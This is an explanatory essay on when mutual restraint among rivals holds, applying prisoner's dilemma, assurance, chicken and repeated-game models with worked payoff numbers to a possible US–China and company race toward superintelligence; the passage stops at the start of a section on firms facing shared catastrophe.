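# When mutual restraint among rivals holds, and whether it could hold in AI development

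## Rivals, restraint and the temptation to break an agreement

Mutual restraint is an arrangement in which rivals each hold back from an action they could take, on the understanding that the others do too. The rivals can be states that limit their navies or companies that delay a risky product. They need not be friends or sign anything. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, gives the example of the Second World War, in which the two sides refrained from using poison gas on each other while using almost every other weapon. A rival defects, or commits a breach, when it openly or secretly takes the action while the others still hold back. Why some of these arrangements last and others collapse is an old question in the study of war and trade, and the rapid advance of artificial intelligence (AI) has made it a practical one for a handful of companies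 and two governments.

The idea that enemies could cooperate over weapons is fairly recent. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin set it out in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*, which treats arms control as "cooperation even between potential enemies". According to Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), they thought that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. Jervis explains that this was hard to accept in the United States of the late 1950s, because talk of common interests with the Soviet Union could be taken for softness on communism, and most people saw military policy and disarmament as opposites. Even hardened cold warriors could name something the two powers might negotiate, but Schelling and Halperin made the bolder claim that the common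 interest lay in military policy, where the conflict looked sharpest.

A common interest is not enough to keep rivals to an agreement. Within a country, a court can act as an enforcer, a body outside the rivals that can detect and punish a breach. States have no enforcer above them, so they cannot guarantee their own promises, as Oye (1985) points out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. Agreements between them have to be self-enforcing, which the economist Lester Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, defines as staying in force only while each party believes it is better off continuing the agreement than ending it. No third party decides whether a violation has occurred or sets the damages. The injured party can only end the agreement, so each party weighs what it would gain from a violation against the future benefits it would lose once the other found out.

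### The four payoffs

Numbers make the pull towards a breach easier to see. Let two rivals each choose once between holding back and advancing, where advancing means pushing ahead with a technology that may be dangerous. Call a rival's payoff T if it advances alone, C if both hold back, R if both advance and so race, and S if it holds back while the other advances. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts values on these in a model of two countries that consider pausing AI development:

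| One rival's payoff | The other holds back | The other advances |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| It advances | T = 3.2 | R = 1.0 |

Gan calculates the payoffs by counting survival as worth 1 and full strategic control as worth another 4, with control split evenly unless one country advances alone. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys both is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and holding back subtracts 0.2. Shared restraint therefore gives each country 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a race gives each 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. A country that advances alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. Gan offers these inputs as an illustration, and nobody has measured them. This matters little for a single round of choices,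 because only the order of the four payoffs affects what the rivals do.

If the other rival holds back, holding back yields 2.5 and advancing yields 3.2, so advancing is better by 0.7. If the other rival advances, holding back yields 0.6 and advancing yields 1.0, so advancing is better by 0.4. A rival therefore does not need to guess what the other will do. The other rival faces the same table and reasons the same way, so both advance and get 1.0 each, when they could each have had 2.5 by holding back. Promising beforehand to hold back does not change any of the four payoffs.

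Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police can convict of only a minor offence unless one of them talks. A suspect who talks while the partner stays silent goes free, and the partner gets a very heavy sentence. If both talk, both get a moderate sentence. Each does better by talking, whatever the partner does, although both would get a light sentence if neither talked. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, includes one with the same structure, in which a defence minister is negotiating with a rival state over autonomous strike drones. A verifiable limit would preserve rough parity, but the minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival honours the limit.

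Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, notes that the prisoner's dilemma gives players both offensive and defensive reasons to defect. The offensive reason is the temptation to exploit a rival that holds back, measured by T minus C, or 0.7. The defensive reason is the fear of being the only one to hold back, measured by R minus S, or 0.4. Even a government that doesn't want to dominate anyone advances if it expects the other side to.

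### When the order of the payoffs changes

Removing the temptation, the fear or both changes the game the rivals are playing. The table below does this by lowering T to 2.0, R to 0.2, or both, while keeping Gan's other numbers the same.

| Game | Order of payoffs | T, C, R, S | A rival's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > C > R > S | 3.2, 2.5, 1.0, 0.6 | Advance, whatever the other does |
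| Assurance game | C > T > R > S | 2.0, 2.5, 1.0, 0.6 | Do what the other does |
| Chicken | T > C > S > R | 3.2, 2.5, 0.2, 0.6 | Do the opposite of the other |
| Harmony | C > T > S > R | 2.0, 2.5, 0.2, 0.6 | Hold back, whatever the other does |

The assurance game is also called the stag hunt. A group of hunters surrounds a stag, and all will eat well if everyone stays in place. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he eats a little, the stag escapes, and the others go hungry. Everyone prefers stag, so the only reason to leave is the suspicion that someone else will, but that can be reason enough. A hunter may doubt that the others understand the situation or can control their impulses. Jervis observes that voicing this doubt makes the others more likely to defect, which makes it more reasonable for the hunter to defect too.

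How much trust a rival needs depends on the payoffs. With those in the table, it does better to hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 44 percent likely to do the same. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, is an assurance game. In their example, shared restraint is worth 10, advancing alone 2, racing 1 and holding back alone 0. At those values, a rival needs only about 11 percent confidence in the other's restraint. A large enough gain from shared restraint can make up for weak trust and imperfect inspection.

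In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but a collision is worse for both. A rival that is sure the other will advance does best to give way, which scores 0.6, while advancing too scores 0.2. Each therefore tries to convince the other that it will never give way, and if both mean it, they collide. Brinkmanship between nuclear powers is the usual example.

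Rivals in harmony need no agreement. Oye mentions the convinced free trader, who thinks open markets are best for a country whether or not its neighbours open theirs. The opposite case is deadlock, in which at least one rival prefers a race to shared restraint (R > C) and no treaty could help. Both cases make the evidence harder to interpret, because an agreement may have lasted without requiring anyone to give up anything, and a race may have continued because one side wanted it.

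Writers on AI disagree about which game the rivals are playing. Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma, while Katzke and Futerman assume an assurance game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) derives several games from one model, depending on how large the feared catastrophe is compared with the prize.

### The security dilemma

The tables assume that each side's payoffs are known. Real rivals have to guess at them, and much of what a state does to protect itself makes the guess more alarming, because many of the ways a state makes itself more secure make others less secure. This problem is called the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. Britain, by contrast, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany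 built up its own fleet before the First World War, the British thought it could only be meant for use against them. Jervis writes that they often overlooked how vulnerable German trade and colonies had always been to the British fleet.

Fear of this kind can keep people from even considering shared restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson compared three cases: Britain alone built a line, Russia alone built one, or both did. He reasoned that if both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off, but if only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off, so building was the better choice. He never mentioned the fourth case, in which neither country built a railway.

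The dilemma is most severe when S is very low. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait until a troublemaker on the Continent had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers on its borders and could not wait. It claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs, which alarmed them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see grounds for an intense security dilemma between the United States and China over AI. Some analysts believe that the first state to reach superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage, a lead too large for its rivals to contest. If they are right, S could mean the loss of independence. AI capability is also harder to measure than the number of planes or missiles, so each side may misjudge how far ahead the other is.

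### What makes restraint easier or harder

Six conditions affect whether restraint holds. The first is how much a rival gains by defecting while the others hold back (T) rather than joining them in restraint (C). If that gain disappears, a prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Another is whether the rivals will deal with each other repeatedly, since one that defects today to get T may lose the benefits of shared restraint later. A third is whether the parties can detect a breach. Without verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply, a rival may believe it is receiving C when it is receiving S, the payoff for holding back while another defects.

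Time matters separately from visibility. The response window is the time between the start of a breach and the point where responding no longer helps. If a rival responds within that window, the defector gets R instead of T. With more rivals, each party has to rely on more promises, and it is more likely that one of them ranks the outcomes differently. An enforcer reduces T by imposing a penalty. If everyone knows about the penalty, each party also has a reason to expect restraint from the others.

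### The AI rivals in late 2026

In AI, companies compete with one another, and so do states. A frontier developer is a company that can build AI models at or near the highest level of capability, and the leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Senior staff from all four are among the 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability, without necessarily stopping it. They said each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which in the terms used above is the fear of receiving S.

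Chinese developers compete with these companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan, backed by more than $53 billion of investment, to reach superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited the plan as a reason for the United States not to stop on its own. How far a follower would lag behind the leader is uncertain. Gan's model uses a lag of six months, a figure from a published scenario.

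All of these developers depend on compute, the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. A company divides its compute between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer, so more for one use leaves less for the others. The second difference between AI and battleships is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. According to the July statement, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Gan describes a possible scenario that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months, with the second half of the capability gain coming in the last three.

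The American and Chinese governments can each enforce restraint on companies in their own territory, but no authority can enforce it on both governments. Washington describes AI development as a race. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level general AI, and President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins. Policy has been less consistent, since his administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Beijing is racing to superintelligence. Their evidence is mostly what China does and says in public, and it concerns the state more than companies such as Alibaba. They also warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American account of a race becomes widely accepted. Cooperation fails this way in an assurance game, where each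 side prefers mutual restraint but abandons it if it expects the other to do so.

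## What a rival gains by moving alone

A rival's incentive to break mutual restraint depends on how much it would gain by advancing alone and how long it could keep that gain. Gan's model of an AI pause lets us vary the gain because it calculates each of the four payoffs from a formula.

Let Y be the value a country puts on surviving, and Z the extra value it puts on full strategic control. Let h be its share of that control when neither country gets ahead of the other. Advancing costs c and holding back costs d. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys both countries is p0 if neither advances, p1 if one does and p2 if both do. Gan then defines the payoffs as follows:

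- Shared restraint: C = (1 − p0)(Y + hZ) − d
- Advancing alone: T = (1 − p1)(Y + Z) − c
- A race: R = (1 − p2)(Y + hZ) − c
- Holding back alone: S = (1 − p1)Y − d

The payoffs of 3.2, 2.5, 1.0 and 0.6 come from setting Y at 1, Z at 4, h at 0.5, c at 0.8 and d at 0.2, with catastrophe probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Y and Z are illustrative, so it matters how much the results depend on them.

### The size of the prize

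If Z varies and the other values stay the same, the payoffs are T = 0.8Z, C = 0.7 + 0.45Z, R = 0.3Z − 0.2 and S = 0.6. A more valuable prize raises T faster than C, because a country that advances alone gets all the control, while one that shares restraint gets half. The temptation, T minus C, is 0.35Z − 0.7, which is positive when Z is above 2. The fear, R minus S, is 0.3Z − 0.8, which is positive when Z is above about 2.67.

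If the prize, Z, is below 2, the two countries are in a harmony game and need no agreement. Between 2 and about 2.67, they are playing chicken. Above 2.67, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a larger prize makes the dilemma worse. At Z = 10, a country gains 2.8 more by advancing alone than by sharing restraint, four times the margin at Z = 4.

No value of Z produces an assurance game here, because as Z rises the temptation appears before the fear does. An assurance game requires a lone advance to be more dangerous. Suppose p1 rises from 0.2 to 0.4 while Z stays at 4, so that one country advancing is as risky as two. T falls to 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2 and S falls to 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.4, while C stays at 2.5 and R at 1.0. This is an assurance game, in which each country holds back only if it is more than two-thirds confident that the other will too. The game changes to this form when p1 passes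 0.34. At p1 = 0.4, the prisoner's dilemma returns if the prize Z rises above 6.

If only the race becomes more dangerous, with p2 rising to 0.6, R drops below S and the countries are playing chicken, but T is still greater than C.

| Values that differ from Gan's | T | C | R | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Z = 4) | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Z = 1 | 0.8 | 1.15 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Harmony |
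| Z = 2.4 | 1.92 | 1.78 | 0.52 | 0.6 | Chicken |
| p1 = 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Assurance game |
| p2 = 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Chicken |

These variations are illustrations, not estimates of what any government wants or of how dangerous AI is. They help show what the disagreement is about. A government that thinks AI is dangerous only because racing makes developers hasty would still like to be the sole developer. A government that thinks AI is dangerous in anyone's hands, including its own, has much less to gain from abandoning restraint.

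### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

The argument for racing assumes that somebody will build superintelligence and that the first country to do so will take nearly everything. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong essay, summarises and rejects the popular version, which is that if we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller case in 2024. According to Rendall and colleagues, he wanted the United States to compete fiercely, partly because a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of that lead to work on safety at the most dangerous moment.

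*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) states the argument mathematically. A global catastrophe would harm a country equally whether it won or lost the race to deploy first. When the country compares winning with losing, that harm cancels out, however large it is, and only the prize matters. The model contains a "suicide region", in which countries deploy early even though the expected result, after allowing for the risk, is negative. Sharing enough of the prize with the loser eliminates that region.

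In Gan's formulas, this reasoning holds only for a country that already expects someone else to deploy. When the risk of catastrophe is 0.4 whether one country deploys or both do (p1 = p2 = 0.4), joining a rival's race doesn't change a country's chance of survival. The value of survival therefore drops out of R minus S, the gain from joining, which is 0.6. It stays in T minus C, the gain from racing when the rival holds back, because the risk is only 0.1 if both hold back.

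Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, also treats AI development as a game in which each player does better by advancing, whatever the others do, and cites the drone war between Russia and Ukraine as evidence. Both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on governing such weapons. This shows how quickly armies at war take up a useful weapon. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because a drone programme carries no comparable risk of destroying its owner along with the enemy.

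### The case for a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' assumptions but argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. They suppose that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. A rival would then see another country's project as a threat to its existence and might attack the project. Gaining an advantage over every other army and AI system would probably require capability to rise very fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control the system. Whoever did control it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens. A country that advances alone faces all of these dangers, so T could be lower than C, as in the assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma.

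In one of their hypothetical examples, a state focused on survival still chooses to build superintelligence. The United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it doesn't build one, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds out of fear, and an assurance that lowered the 20 percent risk to below 10 percent would reverse its choice.

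Katzke and Futerman write as if any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or domestic upheaval would make both countries prefer that nobody build superintelligence. But with Gan's numbers, a lone advance is still worthwhile at a 20 percent risk. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what states want. A country that wants only to survive gains little from controlling rivals that have agreed to hold back, so its T is hardly above its C even before the danger is counted. A country that wants primacy, however, has a large Z, and only a much greater danger would stop it.

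### When a moratorium serves self-interest

In their May 2026 paper, Roussel and colleagues derive several games from one model and calculate when a country's best choice switches between racing and pausing. The paper sets the value of winning safely at 1 and of losing safely at 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A country that races improves its odds of winning, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control, a figure the paper bases on surveys of AI researchers. A country that pauses has lower odds of winning, but if it wins, it does so safely. Let L be the harm that each country expects from a loss of control.

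When two equally capable countries are in a race where the winner gets everything (W = 1) and small differences in capability matter a great deal, the paper's formulas give two thresholds for L, at about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, a country races even if its rival pauses, which is the prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and 8.9, it does what its rival does. Above 8.9, it pauses regardless. With a smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7), the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) has a similar middle range for firms. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop.

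When one country is ahead, the two have different thresholds for pausing. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. Once L passes about 1.4, it pauses whatever the other does, since it will probably win anyway and would rather do so safely. The country behind keeps racing against a paused leader until L passes about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. If L is 2 for both countries, they agree about the danger, but the leader still pauses while the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

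*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, also combines the two readings in one model. Roussel and colleagues report that the model accounts for returns on investment during the race and for states' beliefs about costs and timelines.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

The racers assume that AI will give one side a decisive advantage, as do Katzke and Futerman, but none of them has shown that it will. Katzke and Futerman name two conditions for such an advantage. Military capability would have to leap suddenly, because other states could match a gradual improvement or interfere with it. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, so that a nuclear power could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect AI to find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers,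 or to make a leak-proof missile defence possible. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could thwart these methods and would be hard even for a superintelligence to overcome. If Fearon is right, Z is much smaller than the racers suppose.

A country that gets ahead by breaking a pause may not stay ahead. In Gan's scenario, the follower breaks a 36-month pause at the start and overtakes the leader, which waits until the end. But the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster once it restarts. The breach is worthwhile only if the follower can use its temporary lead before the leader recovers. Whether it can is Gan's assumption, not a result of the model.

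A rival may also copy the leader's work. Soviet spies obtained key information from the Manhattan Project, and Katzke and Futerman expect a similar problem with a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. A state that stole them could close much of the gap at little cost. Knowledge also spreads without theft. In Gan's scenario, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge the leader developed, although this figure follows from assumptions about the follower's lag and nobody has measured it.

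Copying would reduce both the winner's gain and the other country's loss. Suppose the country left behind could copy the winner's system at once, at no cost and with no added risk, and the two then shared control. With Gan's other values, T would fall from 3.2 to 1.6 and S would rise from 0.6 to 2.2, so neither country would have a reason to go first. Real copying takes time and gives a second country a dangerous system, so the effect would be weaker, but it still works against the winner-take-all premise. Katzke and Futerman add that good security does not solve the leader's problem, because rivals that cannot steal the system have more reason to attack the project.

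*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also questions the gain from moving alone, arguing that states may overestimate the benefits of racing and that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. A country that tries to get ahead alone may therefore end up in a race with its rivals.

### Whether rivals believe in the shared danger

Governments act on their own estimates of the danger, which Roussel and colleagues argue are rising. They point to a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and to the Bletchley Declaration of the same year, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Several governments then set up AI safety institutes.

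This is good evidence that experts are worried and that the worry has reached officials, but weak evidence that governments would give up a strategic advantage, because signing a declaration and funding an institute are small sacrifices by comparison. Most of the evidence also dates from 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues find that the current Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend, and has announced that it is pursuing global dominance in AI. They expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction.

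Belief in the danger does not guarantee restraint either. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Gan's baseline describes such officials, who know that a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe and race anyway. A government that becomes convinced of AI's power may raise its estimates of both the danger and the prize, so it may still rank the possible outcomes in the same order.

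Both governments also have to believe that a lone advance is too dangerous. If only one does, the other still faces a prisoner's dilemma and advances. The trust dilemma therefore describes two governments that already share this view of the risk and know that they share it. On the public evidence, the United States and China have not reached that point, and U.S. officials in particular talk as if their country were in a prisoner's dilemma.

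### Decisiveness, uncertainty and safety

If restraint fails, the damage depends on how much safety the rivals give up to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model this choice for two states developing a dangerous military technology. Each state has a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance k is x − s. The chance that state 1 wins is

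e^(m·k1) / (e^(m·k1) + e^(m·k2)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. A performance lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time when m is 1 and 88 percent of the time when m is 10. The winner deploys the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves both states with nothing. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η measures the enmity between them.

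A race is usually more dangerous when the slightest lead decides it, because any safety a state gives up could win it the race. If luck matters more than performance, a state gains little by cutting corners, so it keeps its safety high. Roussel and colleagues calculate the odds with the same formula and find that making the outcome less certain widens the range in which a pause is rational. Doubling their measure of uncertainty, which is the same as halving m, lowers the thresholds for two equal countries from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

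Uncertainty about capability has a less consistent effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare states that know nobody's capability, states that know only their own, and states that know both. States that don't know their own capability are at least as safe as those that do, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Learning the rival's capability can increase or reduce safety, because two states compete less when they discover a wide gap but cut safety sharply when they discover they are close. In the paper's main example, with high enmity, knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own until m reaches 6, and more dangerous after that.

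In the limiting case where the better performer always wins and all rivals know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its capability lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a lead of 0.9 allows full safety, but a lead of 0.3 allows only a third of that and leaves a two-in-three chance of disaster. Inspections that reveal how close two rivals are could therefore increase the risk if the agreement that set them up collapses.

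The danger grows if the loser's work can also cause a disaster. Each state bears the full disadvantage of its own caution, while the other's carelessness undoes part of the benefit. When winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety and η is 0.9, states that know nothing about capability choose only 55 percent as much safety as they do when only the winner's choice matters, provided they were not already choosing the maximum. This case is closer to AI than the basic model, since a country can lose control of an AI system without having won the race.

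Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the United States knew enough to forecast how long a bomb would take, and it then spent heavily to build one faster. This fits the prediction that states take more risks as a race becomes more decisive, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the country had entered a world war.

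The missile race fits the model less well. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's stock of intercontinental missiles, hoping the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country rushed to build its own missiles. In 1961 Washington learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. According to the model, a state that knows it is far ahead should compete less, but by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

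## Repeated dealings and the threat of retaliation

Most rivals have to decide more than once whether to hold back. Two companies that hold back this quarter face the same decision next quarter, and two governments that pause AI development can resume it in any month. A rival that stops holding back today may lose the other's restraint later. Whether that prospect deters it depends on how much it values the future.

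### How patient the rivals have to be

Suppose the two countries in Gan's example choose again every period, with no fixed end, and each receives a payoff of 3.2, 2.5, 1.0 or 0.6 each time. This stretches the example, because Gan's payoffs describe a whole race and a catastrophe would end the dealings for good, but it shows how retaliation works. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives how much the next period counts compared with this one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff is worth 90 percent as much if it comes one period later, and 81 percent if it comes two periods later. Doubt that there will be a next period lowers δ.

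Let each country hold back until somebody commits a breach, and then advance forever. Game theorists call this strategy the grim trigger. A country that keeps the agreement gets C in every period, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). A country that breaks it gets T once and R in every later period, which adds up to T + δR/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With Gan's numbers, the threshold on the right-hand side is 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32, so a country that values the next period only a third as much as this one would still keep the agreement. Raising the prize, Z, from 4 to 10 lifts the threshold to 0.54, but no prize lifts it above 0.7.

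The threat of a permanent race is credible because once one country is sure to advance in every period, the other does best by advancing too. The payoff for holding back alone, S, does not appear in the formula because each country is assumed to expect the other to comply, and the formula does not justify that assumption.

A "period" here is the time a rival takes to notice a breach and respond. If a breach goes unseen for k periods, the country that commits it collects T in each of them before the race begins, and the condition for restraint becomes δ^k ≥ 0.32. A country might also win the contest outright by breaching, and then it would get T forever. If this happens with probability q, and the race otherwise begins after one period, restraint holds only if δ(1 − q) ≥ 0.32.

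| Discount factor | Longest concealment that restraint survives | Highest chance of outright victory that restraint survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 period | 36% |
| 0.7 | 3 periods | 55% |
| 0.9 | 10 periods | 65% |
| 0.99 | 113 periods | 68% |

Patience helps sustain restraint when detection is slow, but does less to deter a breach that could be decisive. As δ approaches 1, the rivals can tolerate almost any delay in detection, but they can never tolerate more than a 68 percent chance that a breach brings outright victory, because a defeated rival cannot retaliate. Each problem also makes the other worse. At δ = 0.9, a breach that stays hidden for five periods is worth committing once its chance of outright victory passes 46 percent.

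### Milder punishments

A permanent race is a harsh response, and both countries would gain by ending it. They could instead agree to race for one period after a breach and then return to restraint. A country that breaches the agreement gains 0.7 now and loses 1.5 in the next period, so this milder threat is enough to deter a breach if δ is at least 0.47.

Tit for tat, which is milder still, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. If a country advances once and then wants to restore restraint, it loses 1.9 by holding back for a period while the other advances. With Gan's numbers, tit for tat deters both a single breach and a permanent one if δ is at least 0.37.

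Tit for tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes how academics and computer hobbyists submitted programs that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Tit for tat won both tournaments, the first with 14 entries and the second with 63. It never scores more than its opponent in a match, since it defects only after the opponent has. It won on average score because it did well with the many programs that were willing to cooperate. Axelrod attributed its success to never defecting first, retaliating at once, forgiving, not trying to beat the opponent, and being easy to understand.

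Knight and colleagues got the surviving 1980s code running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 percent of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which behaves much like tit for tat but can escape cycles of revenge, won 31 percent. The field favored tit for tat because entrants knew the results of the first tournament and many designed programs that would cooperate with it. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, tit for tat fell out of the top 16. Researchers had trained 11 of those 16 by machine. Tit for tat also does worse when players occasionally make a wrong move by accident. The tournaments are good evidence that retaliation and forgiveness can sustain cooperation among players who mostly want it, but weak evidence for any exact rule.

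### What repetition makes possible

Repetition can also support outcomes other than restraint. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. According to the folk theorem, players who are patient enough can sustain in equilibrium any outcome that gives each of them more, on average, than the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. With Gan's numbers, that lowest payoff is 1.0, because a country can always get at least that much by advancing.

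This allows very unequal agreements. Suppose one country advances alone in every fourth period while the other always holds back. The favoured country averages about 2.7 and the other about 2.0. Both do better than in a race, so the threat of a race can sustain even this arrangement. A permanent race is also an equilibrium. The theorem therefore shows when restraint is possible, but not whether rivals will reach it or on what terms.

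Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove a version of the folk theorem for players who discount the future. An earlier proof by James Friedman relied on the grim trigger, which supports only outcomes that everyone prefers to the race. Harsher punishments can support more outcomes, but they may also hurt the punishers, so in Fudenberg and Maskin's construction a player that fails to carry out a punishment is punished next.

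Laboratory experiments support part of the theory. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared repeated prisoner's dilemmas that ended at random with ones of fixed length, and found that the prospect of further rounds reduced opportunism by close to the predicted amount. Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2007) found that cooperation declined with experience when the discount factor and payoffs could not support it, but did not always increase when they could. Passing the threshold of 0.32 is therefore better read as a minimum requirement for cooperation than as a prediction of it. The subjects also knew their payoffs exactly, while no government deciding about AI knows its own that well.

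### Why a known last round undoes cooperation

The grim trigger can deter a breach only if there is a later period in which to punish it. Suppose the two countries agree to a pause that both know will end after 12 months, with no dealings afterwards. In month 12, neither can be punished later, so both advance. In month 11, each knows the other will advance in month 12 whatever happens, so a breach brings no extra punishment and both advance then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so the pause fails from the first day.

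People do not usually behave this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry reports that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments around 1950 in which neither trained nor untrained players followed the argument. *Backward-Induction Arguments* (2022) defends the reasoning for ideally rational players but says it has limited implications for ordinary, imperfect ones. Fudenberg and Maskin discuss an explanation in which players are rational but unsure of each other. If there is even a small chance that a rival will show restraint for as long as others do, a player can benefit from cooperating for most of a long game, either to keep that rival cooperating or to be taken for that kind of player.

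Cooperation can also fail when the game has no final date. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, give an example in which the game never ends but the discount factor starts high and falls towards one half. Mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0, and a player that defects alone gets 4 in one version and 5 in the other. Very patient players can sustain cooperation when that payoff is 4, but they cannot cooperate in any period when it is 5. By the grim-trigger formula, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 in the first version and 0.6 in the second. The discount factor never falls below 0.5, but it eventually falls below 0.6. In the second version, players can therefore foresee a time when the future will count for too little, and cooperation unravels backwards from there.

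AI development could have an end point of this kind. If both governments knew the month after which a rival could no longer respond to a lead, that month would act as a last round. Nobody knows such a date, which makes restraint easier to sustain. But in Gan's model the response window shrinks as compute grows, which suggests that the threat of retaliation may weaken over time even if no one can say when it will fail.

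### When a disaster would end both firms' profits

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that care only about profit. Their capability accumulates, whereas the repeated prisoner's dilemma starts afresh in each period. The model also includes the possibility of a disaster large enough to leave the firms nothing to compete for.

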